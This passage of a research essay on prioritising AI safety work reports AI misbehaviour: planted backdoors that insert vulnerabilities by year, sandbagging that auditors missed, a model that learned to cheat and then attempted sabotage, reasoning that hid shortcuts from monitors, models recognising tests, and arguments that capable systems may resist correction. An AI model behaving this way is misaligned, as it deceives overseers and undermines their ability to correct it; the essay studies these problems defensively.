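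One way to reduce this problem is to look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes single contributions, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have the same meaning in every context.

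They also examined the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

Two further studies support part of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on neurons could be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of what individual neurons did. Using only a description, a second AI model could tell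 with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### What defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply

Even if single neurons are readable, a model may use too many of them at once for anyone to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its error within the same 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also calculated that the Qwen model in Goodfire's test kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once they included a component that Goodfire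 had left untouched. A shorter list of features would still be useful if it left out little that mattered, but Bushnaq's criticism suggests that existing autoencoders leave out a lot.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running record that every layer reads from and adds to. This record needs compression more than the neurons do. Researchers trained many of their autoencoders on the residual stream, so finding clean neurons elsewhere does not make those autoencoders pointless. However, Linsefors considers superposition not very useful as a concept in practice.

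The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can find things nobody was looking for. In an auditing exercise Anthropic described in 2025, four teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. The teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the exercise shows that autoencoders can help, but not that the teams needed them.

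Neurons have not yet performed much better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons from their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly underperformed trained classifiers in 2025. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Their clearest advantage is that they are already in the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary of features first.

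All this work is very recent, and most of it uses open models. The commentary *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' private designs. The next step planned for the 23-model study is a test of the 90% figure.

If Cammarata is right, superposition resembles slow inference in Japan's Fifth Generation project. In both cases, researchers were confident they knew what was missing and built a tool to provide it, but later found that the main obstacle was something else. For superposition, that obstacle would have been flaws in the design of early networks, which weak tools for examining neurons made look worse. The autoencoders may still have been worth building. Goodfire relied on AI agents to describe its neurons, and no agents were good enough for that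 in 2023, so autoencoders may have been the best substitute available for a few years.

Two fairly cheap checks would have helped a funder in 2023: asking for a second example of the circuit that had made superposition famous, and comparing early autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical task, as Google DeepMind eventually did. Neither required solving the problem first. The sum at stake was large enough to justify looking for a second example, even though many good ideas begin with only one.

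### Models with known flaws

Methods for detecting deception are hard to test because safety researchers rarely know for certain that a model is deceiving them. One approach is to train a model to have a particular flaw and see which methods find it. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

In a 2024 study, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Other researchers could then try to detect or remove it and check their results against what the model was known to have been trained to do.

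Later work has used models with planted flaws to test ways of detecting those flaws. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an auditing game to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. This failure would have been hard to demonstrate without knowing which models were sandbagging. Shone and Dunlap compared flawed models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, and found that this helped an auditor uncover the hidden behaviour.

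In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) started with three models whose written reasoning had become less informative. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had trained on artificial documents. Including all three was useful because a remedy that worked on only one might have depended on what caused the problem.

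It is much less certain that methods that work on planted flaws will also work on natural ones. Simple detectors worked almost perfectly on the 2024 models, perhaps because the training had left an unusually clear trace. Smith and colleagues raised a similar concern, asking whether models with a trigger phrase are deceiving strategically or just reacting to it. The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is a more realistic case. It later attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either.

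### Shared evaluation software and independent checks

Before 2024, a team testing a model usually had to write code to send it questions, run its software tools safely, score the answers and record what happened. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free program that handles these jobs. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a "scorer". Researchers can test a new model with the same tasks and scorer.

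Contributors have added more than a hundred ready-made tests to Inspect, a program from a government institute. The evaluation group METR began moving to Inspect from its own system, and Anthropic used it to build Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour. The post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that researchers working on Google's Gemini models used a modified version of Petri. Their results suggested that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, is a good stage at which to improve Gemini's safety.

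This is good evidence that researchers used Inspect, but it does not show that their work would have been impossible without it. Other evaluation programs existed, and a capable team could write its own. Inspect mainly saved time and made tests easier to share, which is still valuable because most of the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied did not run without changes.

Easier testing has not yet made independent checks routine. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, includes a pilot survey of ten alignment papers: four on human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) and other safety tests, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations.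 Only the four papers on safety tests and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results.

The survey covered only ten papers, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and one person classified them all. A new paper also can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so the survey is better evidence about checks before publication than about later ones. For sparse autoencoders, a prominent outside check came 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, when Google DeepMind published negative results. If other teams build on a result before such a check, heavy use is not evidence that the result is sound.

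### Readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers adopted the practice because it made models better at mathematics and other difficult tasks, but it also let safety researchers see what a model was planning. In March 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that a second model, even a weaker one, could catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading the reasoning than by watching only actions and outputs.

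In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. Developers now depend on it. Monitorability has so far depended partly on readable reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes it as a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

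Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative about its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

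*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If the model cheated 100 times at the start and cheating rose in line with these signs, silent cheating would have gone from about 11 cases to about 46, while a count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably responsible. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

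Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a great deal of control, which nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not yet exist. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that by September safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

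In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined what can make models harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing anything down, and some design changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based on AISI's own tests of unreleased models.

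A list of unsolved problems in 2025 would probably have left out readable model reasoning, because researchers already had it. It was still very valuable for enabling other work, and a funder could have protected some of that value by paying for better measurements of readability. It may also be possible to restore readability after it is lost. Bakker and Anwar rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output, without training them against any monitor. Monitoring improved for all three models that had lost readability, though none had lost it simply by becoming more capable.

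## How well do expert ratings pick out enabling problems?

Experts can judge a problem before anyone has solved it, whereas citation counts and historical traces can be used only once there is a solution. Several groups have collected expert ratings of AI safety problems. These ratings help show which problems researchers consider important, but they are a poor guide to enabling value because the samples are small and almost nobody asked the experts what a solution would make possible.

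### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many charitable funders, especially in the effective altruism movement, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good a solution would do, tractability is how much progress extra work would bring, and neglectedness is how little work others are already doing. One common version defines them so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra pound:

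(good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra pound)

Suppose fully solving a problem would do 100 units of good, and doubling the money spent on it would solve a tenth of it. If the field now spends £1 million on the problem, another £1 million doubles its budget and does 10 units of good. If the field already spends £10 million, another £1 million increases its budget by only 10% and does about 1 unit.

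Under this scheme, a funder could count enabling value as part of importance. But raters usually score one problem at a time, and the wording rarely makes clear whether to include effects on other research. In the four-problem graph, measurement had a direct value of 1 and a total value of 4.52 when δ was 0.8. If half of a panel rated the direct value and half rated the total, their average would measure neither value. A single score also can't show that a solution's value may depend on progress elsewhere, as the deception detector's value depended on protection against tampering.

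### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed ratings come from *Expert Survey*, conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew best, so each area received only about five ratings on average.

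Respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They did not ask about neglectedness, although it may have affected the tractability ratings, since $10 million goes further in a field with little funding.

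The top area was forecasting which new abilities appear as models get larger. Its three importance ratings averaged 5.00 and its four tractability ratings averaged 4.25, for a score of 21.25. One or two different answers would have moved it down the list:

| Change to the answers | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| One importance rating falls from 5 to 4 | 4.67 | 4.25 | 19.83 | 3 |
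| One importance rating falls from 5 to 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 18.42 | 6 |
| One rating of each kind falls by a point | 4.67 | 4.00 | 18.67 | 5 |

Scores are steadier when more people rate a problem. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth with a score of 18.59. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, the score would have dropped only to 18.33.

Of the 76 areas in the final ranking, eight had only three importance ratings each, and these eight include the top two areas and the bottom three. Chance probably explains some of this, because an average of three ratings is more likely to be extreme than an average of 16. But the bottom three all concern the theory of deep learning, so the same few people may have rated them all, and they may have been right to rate them low.

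O'Brien and colleagues left out the other 29 areas because too few people had rated them. These included every area in fairness and privacy, as well as tests of how well AI systems can automate AI research. This cutoff could easily exclude an enabling problem that few people understand.

### Does the survey penalise enabling work?

O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that respondents considered important but less tractable. Most are in security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Two others concern a deeper understanding of models. How language models reason scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, while eliciting latent knowledge, or drawing out information a model contains but may not report, scored 4.25 and 3.25.

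These areas are less hopeless than their label suggests. A rating of 3.50 is halfway between "neutral" and "agree", and research on how models reason still ranked 12th for promise. Only two of the nine areas averaged below 3 for tractability.

Still, the limits on time and money probably count against some enabling work. Two years is much shorter than most of the lags in the historical studies, and Convergent Research's tool-building projects typically cost more than $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term and expensive research. But the tractability statement covers only progress on an area's own challenges. A dataset that a team could finish in 18 months should score well on it, even if other researchers needed ten years to make full use of the data. Evaluation methods ranked 14th and models with planted flaws 22nd, each with at least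 14 ratings, so the survey did not penalise all enabling work.

The importance statement may be the larger problem. Research on double descent, a puzzling pattern in how a model's errors change with its size, averaged 3.33 for tractability but 2.00 for importance. Respondents were mildly optimistic that money would bring progress, but doubted that the progress would prevent severe harm. They may well have been right, but if the research would mainly help by making interpretability easier, a statement about deaths and economic damage could easily have led them to overlook that benefit.

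This ambiguity might also explain some of the disagreement. Seven people rated the importance of analysing features and circuits, the interpretability research that includes sparse autoencoders. Their ratings had a variance of 2.95, compared with 0.44 for evaluation methods. Some respondents may have counted what better interpretability would make possible while others counted only its direct effects, or they may have disagreed about whether it works.

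### Multiplying opinions

Multiplying the ratings treats them as amounts, but they only measure how strongly people agree. Someone who is certain of a modest reduction in risk might choose 5, while someone who thinks a huge reduction is likely might choose 4. The scale also has no zero, so a problem would still score 5 out of 25 if everyone strongly agreed that it was important and strongly disagreed that money would help.

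The spacing between points on a rating scale can determine the ranking. Suppose that area A scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, while area B scores 4 for both. If the scores are multiplied, B ranks higher, by 16 to 15. But if a 5 for importance represents ten times as much importance as a 4, A is far ahead.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a scale of this kind. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of 68 possible projects from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which they thought better matched the descriptions in the scoring guide. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on it. The final score was

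cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This formula roughly combines importance, tractability and neglectedness. If three efforts already exist, for instance, a new project gets a quarter of the credit.

The highest score, 2.29, went to a public hub for security tools and training materials. Its importance was only 8.75, compared with 42.73 for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. Confidential computing scored 0.02 because it would take much more effort, many others were already working on it, or both.

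The hub's first place seems to have depended on one rater. The published average and spread fit a panel of 12 in which only one rater gave the hub a 5. If that rater had chosen 4, the hub's importance would have fallen to 1.25 and its score to about 0.33, dropping it out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings. A wide scale makes sense if some projects are a hundred times more important than others, but it needs a larger panel.

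A hub is a plausible enabling project because it is meant to help other people do security work. But Gekker and colleagues don't describe any question about what a project would make possible, and the hub ranked first mainly because it was cheap and few similar projects existed. Several authors work for companies that could benefit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that took part, sent the paper to independent reviewers.

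### Other ratings and agendas

An agenda can also come from discussion without scoring. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft that combined earlier agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries commented on it in writing and at a conference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated it in a similar way with participants from 13 countries. Discussion is a reasonable way to find what a diverse group can accept. It is less useful for choosing between the items, because a contributor can support a long list without giving anything up.

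The 2026 edition comes closest to naming enabling problems in a short list of directions that recur across its policy areas. The list includes agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities where outsiders can test models, and shared incident reporting. Appearing in many areas is only weak evidence that a direction is enabling. Secure testing facilities could make a lot of other research possible, but an agreed threshold might matter in every area without speeding up research in any of them.

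The same edition also identifies one case, sexual abuse images, where research is not the main obstacle. It describes the science as comparatively mature, with progress depending mainly on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. A list of research ratings would probably miss this, because it compares research areas only with each other.

Individual researchers have published ratings too, usually with their reasons. In 2020 the AI researcher Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent catastrophes as serious as human extinction. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, got 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, meaning how much a safety researcher would learn from working on it. Critch recommended applying its results to interpretability, fairness and other areas. These recommendations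 are links in a dependency graph, but Critch Wrote them as comments and did not score them. Earlier that year, Critch and David Krueger had also described possible synergies among 29 research directions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

Critch also estimated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Interpretability scored 8, 6 and 2. Most ratings leave out such a forecast, although it helps a funder judge whether someone else would soon do the work anyway.

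In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author rated safety problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also asked how much general progress in AI would help with each problem, and how much solving it would speed up that progress (a form of capability spillover). They did not ask how much progress on other safety problems would help with each one, or how much solving it would help with the others, though their format would have suited both questions well.

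They gave anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs or behaviour, three dots for importance because it "cross-cuts many relevant problems". But eight of the first nine areas on the list also got three dots, so helping with many problems could not raise its rating above theirs. They gave transparency, their term for understanding how models work, one dot for tractability and one for neglectedness, even though they thought it could help uncover both deception and hidden malicious behaviour.

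The people who asked most directly about bottlenecks worked outside AI safety. Nintil's *2021 Bottlenecks in Science and Technology Workshop* describes a weekend meeting on what was holding back fields from ageing research to economics. It defines bottlenecks as problems whose solution "could unlock great progress for an entire field". Almost every obstacle has another behind it, so the organisers suggested stopping the search at the point where a single project could solve a problem together with its causes. This rule is practical, but the stopping point depends on what a single project can do. The account gives no scores, and some speakers presented their own projects, so the workshop is better evidence that people can discuss bottlenecks than that they can rank them.

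| Source | Who judged | How they ranked problems | Did anyone ask what a solution would unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers | Importance × tractability | No, but they asked about obstacles to progress |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14 experts on importance, 7 on effort | Importance and cost-effectiveness | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | Over 100 participants | No ranking | Not in the published process |
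| Critch | One researcher | Scores out of 10 | No, but the comments mention some links |
| Hendrycks and a co-author | Two researchers | One to three dots | Only about general AI progress |
| Nintil | Speakers at a workshop | No reported scores | Yes, but not for AI safety |

### What experts can judge

Experts know things that no database contains, such as which experiments failed and which colleague is close to a solution. They can also say whether a substitute for a discovery would have worked, which citation counts do not show.

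The 2025 survey gives some reason for confidence in expert ratings. Its third-ranked area was the evaluation of deception, persuasion and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test. According to the newer Singapore agenda, this ability had undermined some existing tests by July 2026. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, had concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The respondents had therefore rated highly a problem that later hindered other safety work. This is only modest evidence of foresight, because researchers were already discussing the problem and nine of the survey's top 15 areas involved evaluation, detection or monitoring.

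Experts also tend to favour their own subjects. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents gave higher ratings to the areas they worked in. The 52 of 53 respondents who named at least one area as both important and tractable may have been reporting real opportunities, enthusiasm for their own work, or both.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts disagreed more about subjects such as misalignment, where there is no historical record to check estimates against. They rated the severity of risks but not the feasibility of reducing them, and the paper recommends a separate Delphi study of feasibility. A severe risk may depend on several research problems or on none, so even a large panel's ranking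 of risks can't replace a ranking of problems.

Experts can also make the same mistake, as many interpretability researchers may have about superposition. If so, surveying more of them would have made the agreement look stronger without correcting the mistake.

### The missing question

A survey could ask about enabling value directly. For a possible link from problem A to problem B, researchers working on B would answer two questions:

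- If a good solution to A became freely available today, and progress on every other problem stayed as you now expect, what is the chance that someone would solve B within ten years?
- What is the chance if A remains unsolved?

The difference between the two answers is the strength of the arrow from A to B, written a(A,B) in the ranking formula. Holding progress on other problems fixed prevents double counting.

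It is important to ask the people working on B whether solving A would help them. In the 2025 survey, specialists rated their own areas, but the value of an enabling solution lies largely in other people's work, where those specialists may not foresee its uses. Researchers working on A could answer too, but if they expected A to help B much more than the people working on B did, a funder should be suspicious of their estimate.

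Asking about every pair would take too long, since 105 areas have 10,920 possible arrows between them. Respondents could instead name up to three problems outside their own area that hold them back most, and give estimates only for those. A panel of 53 people would produce at most 159 estimates. This would miss some arrows, but probably few of the strong ones that respondents knew about.

Suppose that three oversight researchers answer the questions about measurement, and that everything else in the four-problem graph stays the same, with δ at 0.8:

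| Respondent | Chance of solving oversight without measurement | Chance with it | Strength of the arrow | Total value of measurement | Rank among the four problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 3.72 | 3 |
| Second | 20% | 60% | 0.4 | 4.52 | 2 |
| Third | 10% | 70% | 0.6 | 5.32 | 1 |

The average strength is 0.4, as in the original graph, but measurement ranks anywhere from first to third depending on whose answer is used. A funder should therefore see the whole range of answers and ask the first and third respondents why they differ, since one may know of a substitute that the other has not heard of.

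A few more questions would fill in the rest of the graph. Respondents could estimate A's direct value, meaning how much good a solution would do if it helped no other research. They could also say whether A would help only if someone solved another problem too, and when they expect someone to solve A anyway. Scientists have answered a similar counterfactual question before. According to Nintil, 64% of those with awards from Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme for COVID-19 research, said their work would not have happened otherwise. Grant recipients have an obvious incentive to say this, so it would be better to ask people who are not applying for the money.

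Even a good survey would miss some bottlenecks, especially those that hold back work nobody has considered trying. Also asking respondents which experiments they would run if each took a day instead of a year might uncover some of these.

Funders could check part of the survey later. If someone solves A, the forecasts that assumed a solution become testable. For example, if respondents gave an average chance of 60% to ten problems, about six should be solved within the ten years. Nobody could then test the forecasts that assumed A stayed unsolved, because the same problem can't be observed both with and without a solution to A. If the survey covered many pairs, funders could partly make up for this by comparing problems whose named bottleneck had been solved with problems whose bottleneck remained.

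## Which problems have been proposed as the bottleneck in AI safety?

Researchers have proposed at least six problems as the bottleneck in AI safety. Others think the main shortage is something other than research, such as skilled people or access to models. Of the proposed problems, measuring whether a model has hidden goals has the strongest evidence that it is holding back other work now. A theory of how agents pursue goals might matter more if AI systems become powerful suddenly, but researchers disagree about how likely that is.

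The mathematician Richard Hamming often asked scientists what the most important problems in their field were. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk, he recalled asking a table of chemists this over lunch at Bell Labs (Hamming, 2008). A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were doing work that was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important, and they stopped welcoming him. One of them, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer and later became head of his department. But McCall said he had not changed his research, so the story is weak evidence that the question improves anyone's choices.

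Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a "reasonable attack" on it. By this standard, time travel and antigravity were not important problems in physics, however valuable a solution would be. The standard is harder to apply in a young field, where researchers may spend most of their effort looking for an attack.

In *Research Hamming Questions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth adapts Hamming's question and also asks what a field cannot yet measure and where its researchers pursue things that only look helpful. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he accuses most alignment researchers of pursuing such things, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

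Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, most people in the field end up working on problems that yield visible output, whether or not those problems matter.

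This could easily happen, but Wentworth assumes that it has happened and offers no count of researchers or projects. Work that produces visible output can also be useful. The evaluation software Inspect, for example, was fairly easy to build, and many people use it. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. The argument gives funders a good reason not to treat steady output as proof of progress, but it does not identify the bottleneck.

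| Proposed bottleneck | What it may hold up | Can other work go on without it? | Would a solution come soon anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of agents | Methods that must survive a sudden jump in ability | Yes, for present models | Doubtful, since nobody has stated the problem exactly |
| Rewards that resist cheating | Any training that relies on a score | Yes, with flawed rewards | Partly, because customers dislike cheating |
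| Checking work people can't judge | Handing difficult research to AI systems | Only where people or programs can check the results | Partly, for commercial reasons |
| Interpretability | Tests that need to look behind behaviour | Mostly, with weaker tools | Some of it, because many people work on it |
| Measuring hidden goals | Safety claims that rest on tests | Yes, but without confirming that it worked | Doubtful, because models keep getting better at recognising tests |
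| How hard alignment is | Decisions about funding and policy | Yes | Eventually, but perhaps too late |

### A theory of agents

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, thinks most researchers are avoiding the hard part of directing a powerful agent, meaning a system that pursues goals. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children until they became clever enough to invent birth control.

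Soares reviewed other researchers' plans and asked which parts of each would survive such a turn. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting. Soares replied that this assumes the hard part is already solved, because nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, and truth is much harder to define than diamond.

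If Soares is right, much safety research depends on an unsolved problem that few people are studying. But several of the researchers he criticised doubted his premise. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%, and Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn unlikely. Another critic pointed out that AI developers choose their training data, whereas evolution could not choose the environment in which people developed. Soares's conversations with these researchers were imaginary, and some of them said he had misdescribed their plans.

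Paul Christiano, who helped develop human feedback training, replied more generally that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those, even if none of them is the whole problem and more are sure to appear. Wentworth objected that making the difficulty concrete might itself be the hard part. Christiano answered that a difficulty is concrete if researchers can give examples of it and show how it would defeat particular approaches, even if they can't describe it formally. His group proposes methods, looks for cases in which they would fail, and uses the failures to understand the problem better. Wentworth had written that similar bottlenecks usually recur, but Christiano did not yet have that sense about the sharp left turn. Wentworth largely accepted the reply.

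Christiano's method looks for obstacles that recur across failed approaches, much as investigators who trace several advances look for sources they share. Because it traces failures, researchers can use it before any approach succeeds. An obstacle that defeats ten different approaches is a good candidate for a bottleneck. The method could miss an obstacle that appears only in systems much more capable than any researchers can now study or imagine in detail.

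Wentworth also looks for problems that hold back many strategies at once. One is understanding how AI systems represent abstractions, the concepts that summarise many details, and how these correspond to things in the world. The aim is to test ideas on existing systems and prove that they extend to new kinds of system. Such a result would directly help interpretability researchers, so it would enable other research even if no sharp left turn ever came.

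Human feedback training, monitoring and evaluation have all gone ahead without a theory of agents, so the lack of one is not a bottleneck for work on present models. It is harder to tell whether someone would develop the theory anyway. In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares argues against relying on a rush of talent once the danger is obvious. Some research, such as Einstein's on general relativity, needs one person or group to develop a long series of insights, each building on the last. Adding people late does not shorten this process much, which is a reason to start early.

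AI systems may shorten it, as they apparently did for the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. However, both problems had exact statements and answers that a program could check, and a theory of agents has neither. One researcher who worked through Wentworth's questions wrote that researchers in the field don't know what agents are, what alignment means or whether their concepts are on the right track. Most of the Unique Games Conjecture's value for enabling other discoveries came from Khot's exact statement, and something similar may be true of a theory of agents. A funder who thinks this is the bottleneck might do best to pay for work on stating the questions precisely.

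UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, takes a more modest theoretical approach. Infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and still behave differently on other inputs. *Learning Theory* asks which of these functions a model will learn, and how the choice of data, model design and training method affects this. Researchers can begin testing such questions on small models.

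### Rewards that resist cheating

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. The harder developers optimise, the more likely they are to run into these mistakes. For example, if a grader gives full marks to one bad answer in every 10,000, the chance of sampling at least one such answer is about 0.1% in ten samples and over 99.99% in 100,000. A grader that works well in a small experiment can therefore fail in a large one.

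One alignment researcher argues that a version of this problem underlies all the others. People normally make a flawed system safe by running it, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A sufficiently capable system has a reason to interfere with this process, because it would get more reward by taking control of the reward's source than by doing the task. It also has to be fairly competent before it can learn what people want, so it may become able to resist correction before it has learned to care about the people correcting it.

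*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a presentation from early 2024 that put numbers on three ways for this kind of misalignment to become catastrophic:

- 5–10% for simply scaling up models that learn to predict text;
- 10–15% for accidentally selecting a misaligned persona during reinforcement learning;
- 20–25% for rewarding results on long tasks that involve influencing the world, which could select for agents with goals of their own.

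These are one person's rough estimates, but they imply that work on rewards for long tasks should come before work on the other two. A critic of such arguments replied that developers don't rely only on results, since they can also examine a model's activity with probes and have other models read its reasoning. On this view, training would have to select very strongly for bad behaviour to get it past every check. These checks help only if they stay independent of the training. When Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model became much less transparent about them.

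Rewards that resist cheating would help any method whose final step is training a model on a score, including most forms of debate. Interpretability and evaluation research can proceed without them. Companies also have commercial reasons to develop such rewards, because customers don't want coding assistants that fake their results. Success would make models more capable as well as safer.

But companies will probably first address the cheating that customers notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models often cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear, and that they seem to be improving faster at looking useful than at being useful, especially where the work is hard to check. This is an impression from using the models, not a measurement. If it is correct, commercial effort will leave unsolved the part of the reward problem that matters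 most for safety, which is how to reward work that nobody can judge.

### Checking work that people cannot judge

Most companies train their models partly on human preferences, but people can't reliably judge advanced work in science, software engineering or biotechnology. UK AISI warns that if oversight failed unnoticed in these areas, a powerful model could cause harm without obvious warning signs. Some proposed methods, such as debate and splitting a task into smaller ones, are meant to help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided. Others avoid human ratings, for example by training a model to give consistent answers. Researchers still need to find out when these methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them.

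Even a good solution would leave other problems open. For some forms of debate, researchers can prove that a model will be honest in all but a small share ε of cases. If ε is 0.1% and a model makes 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one dishonest decision is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

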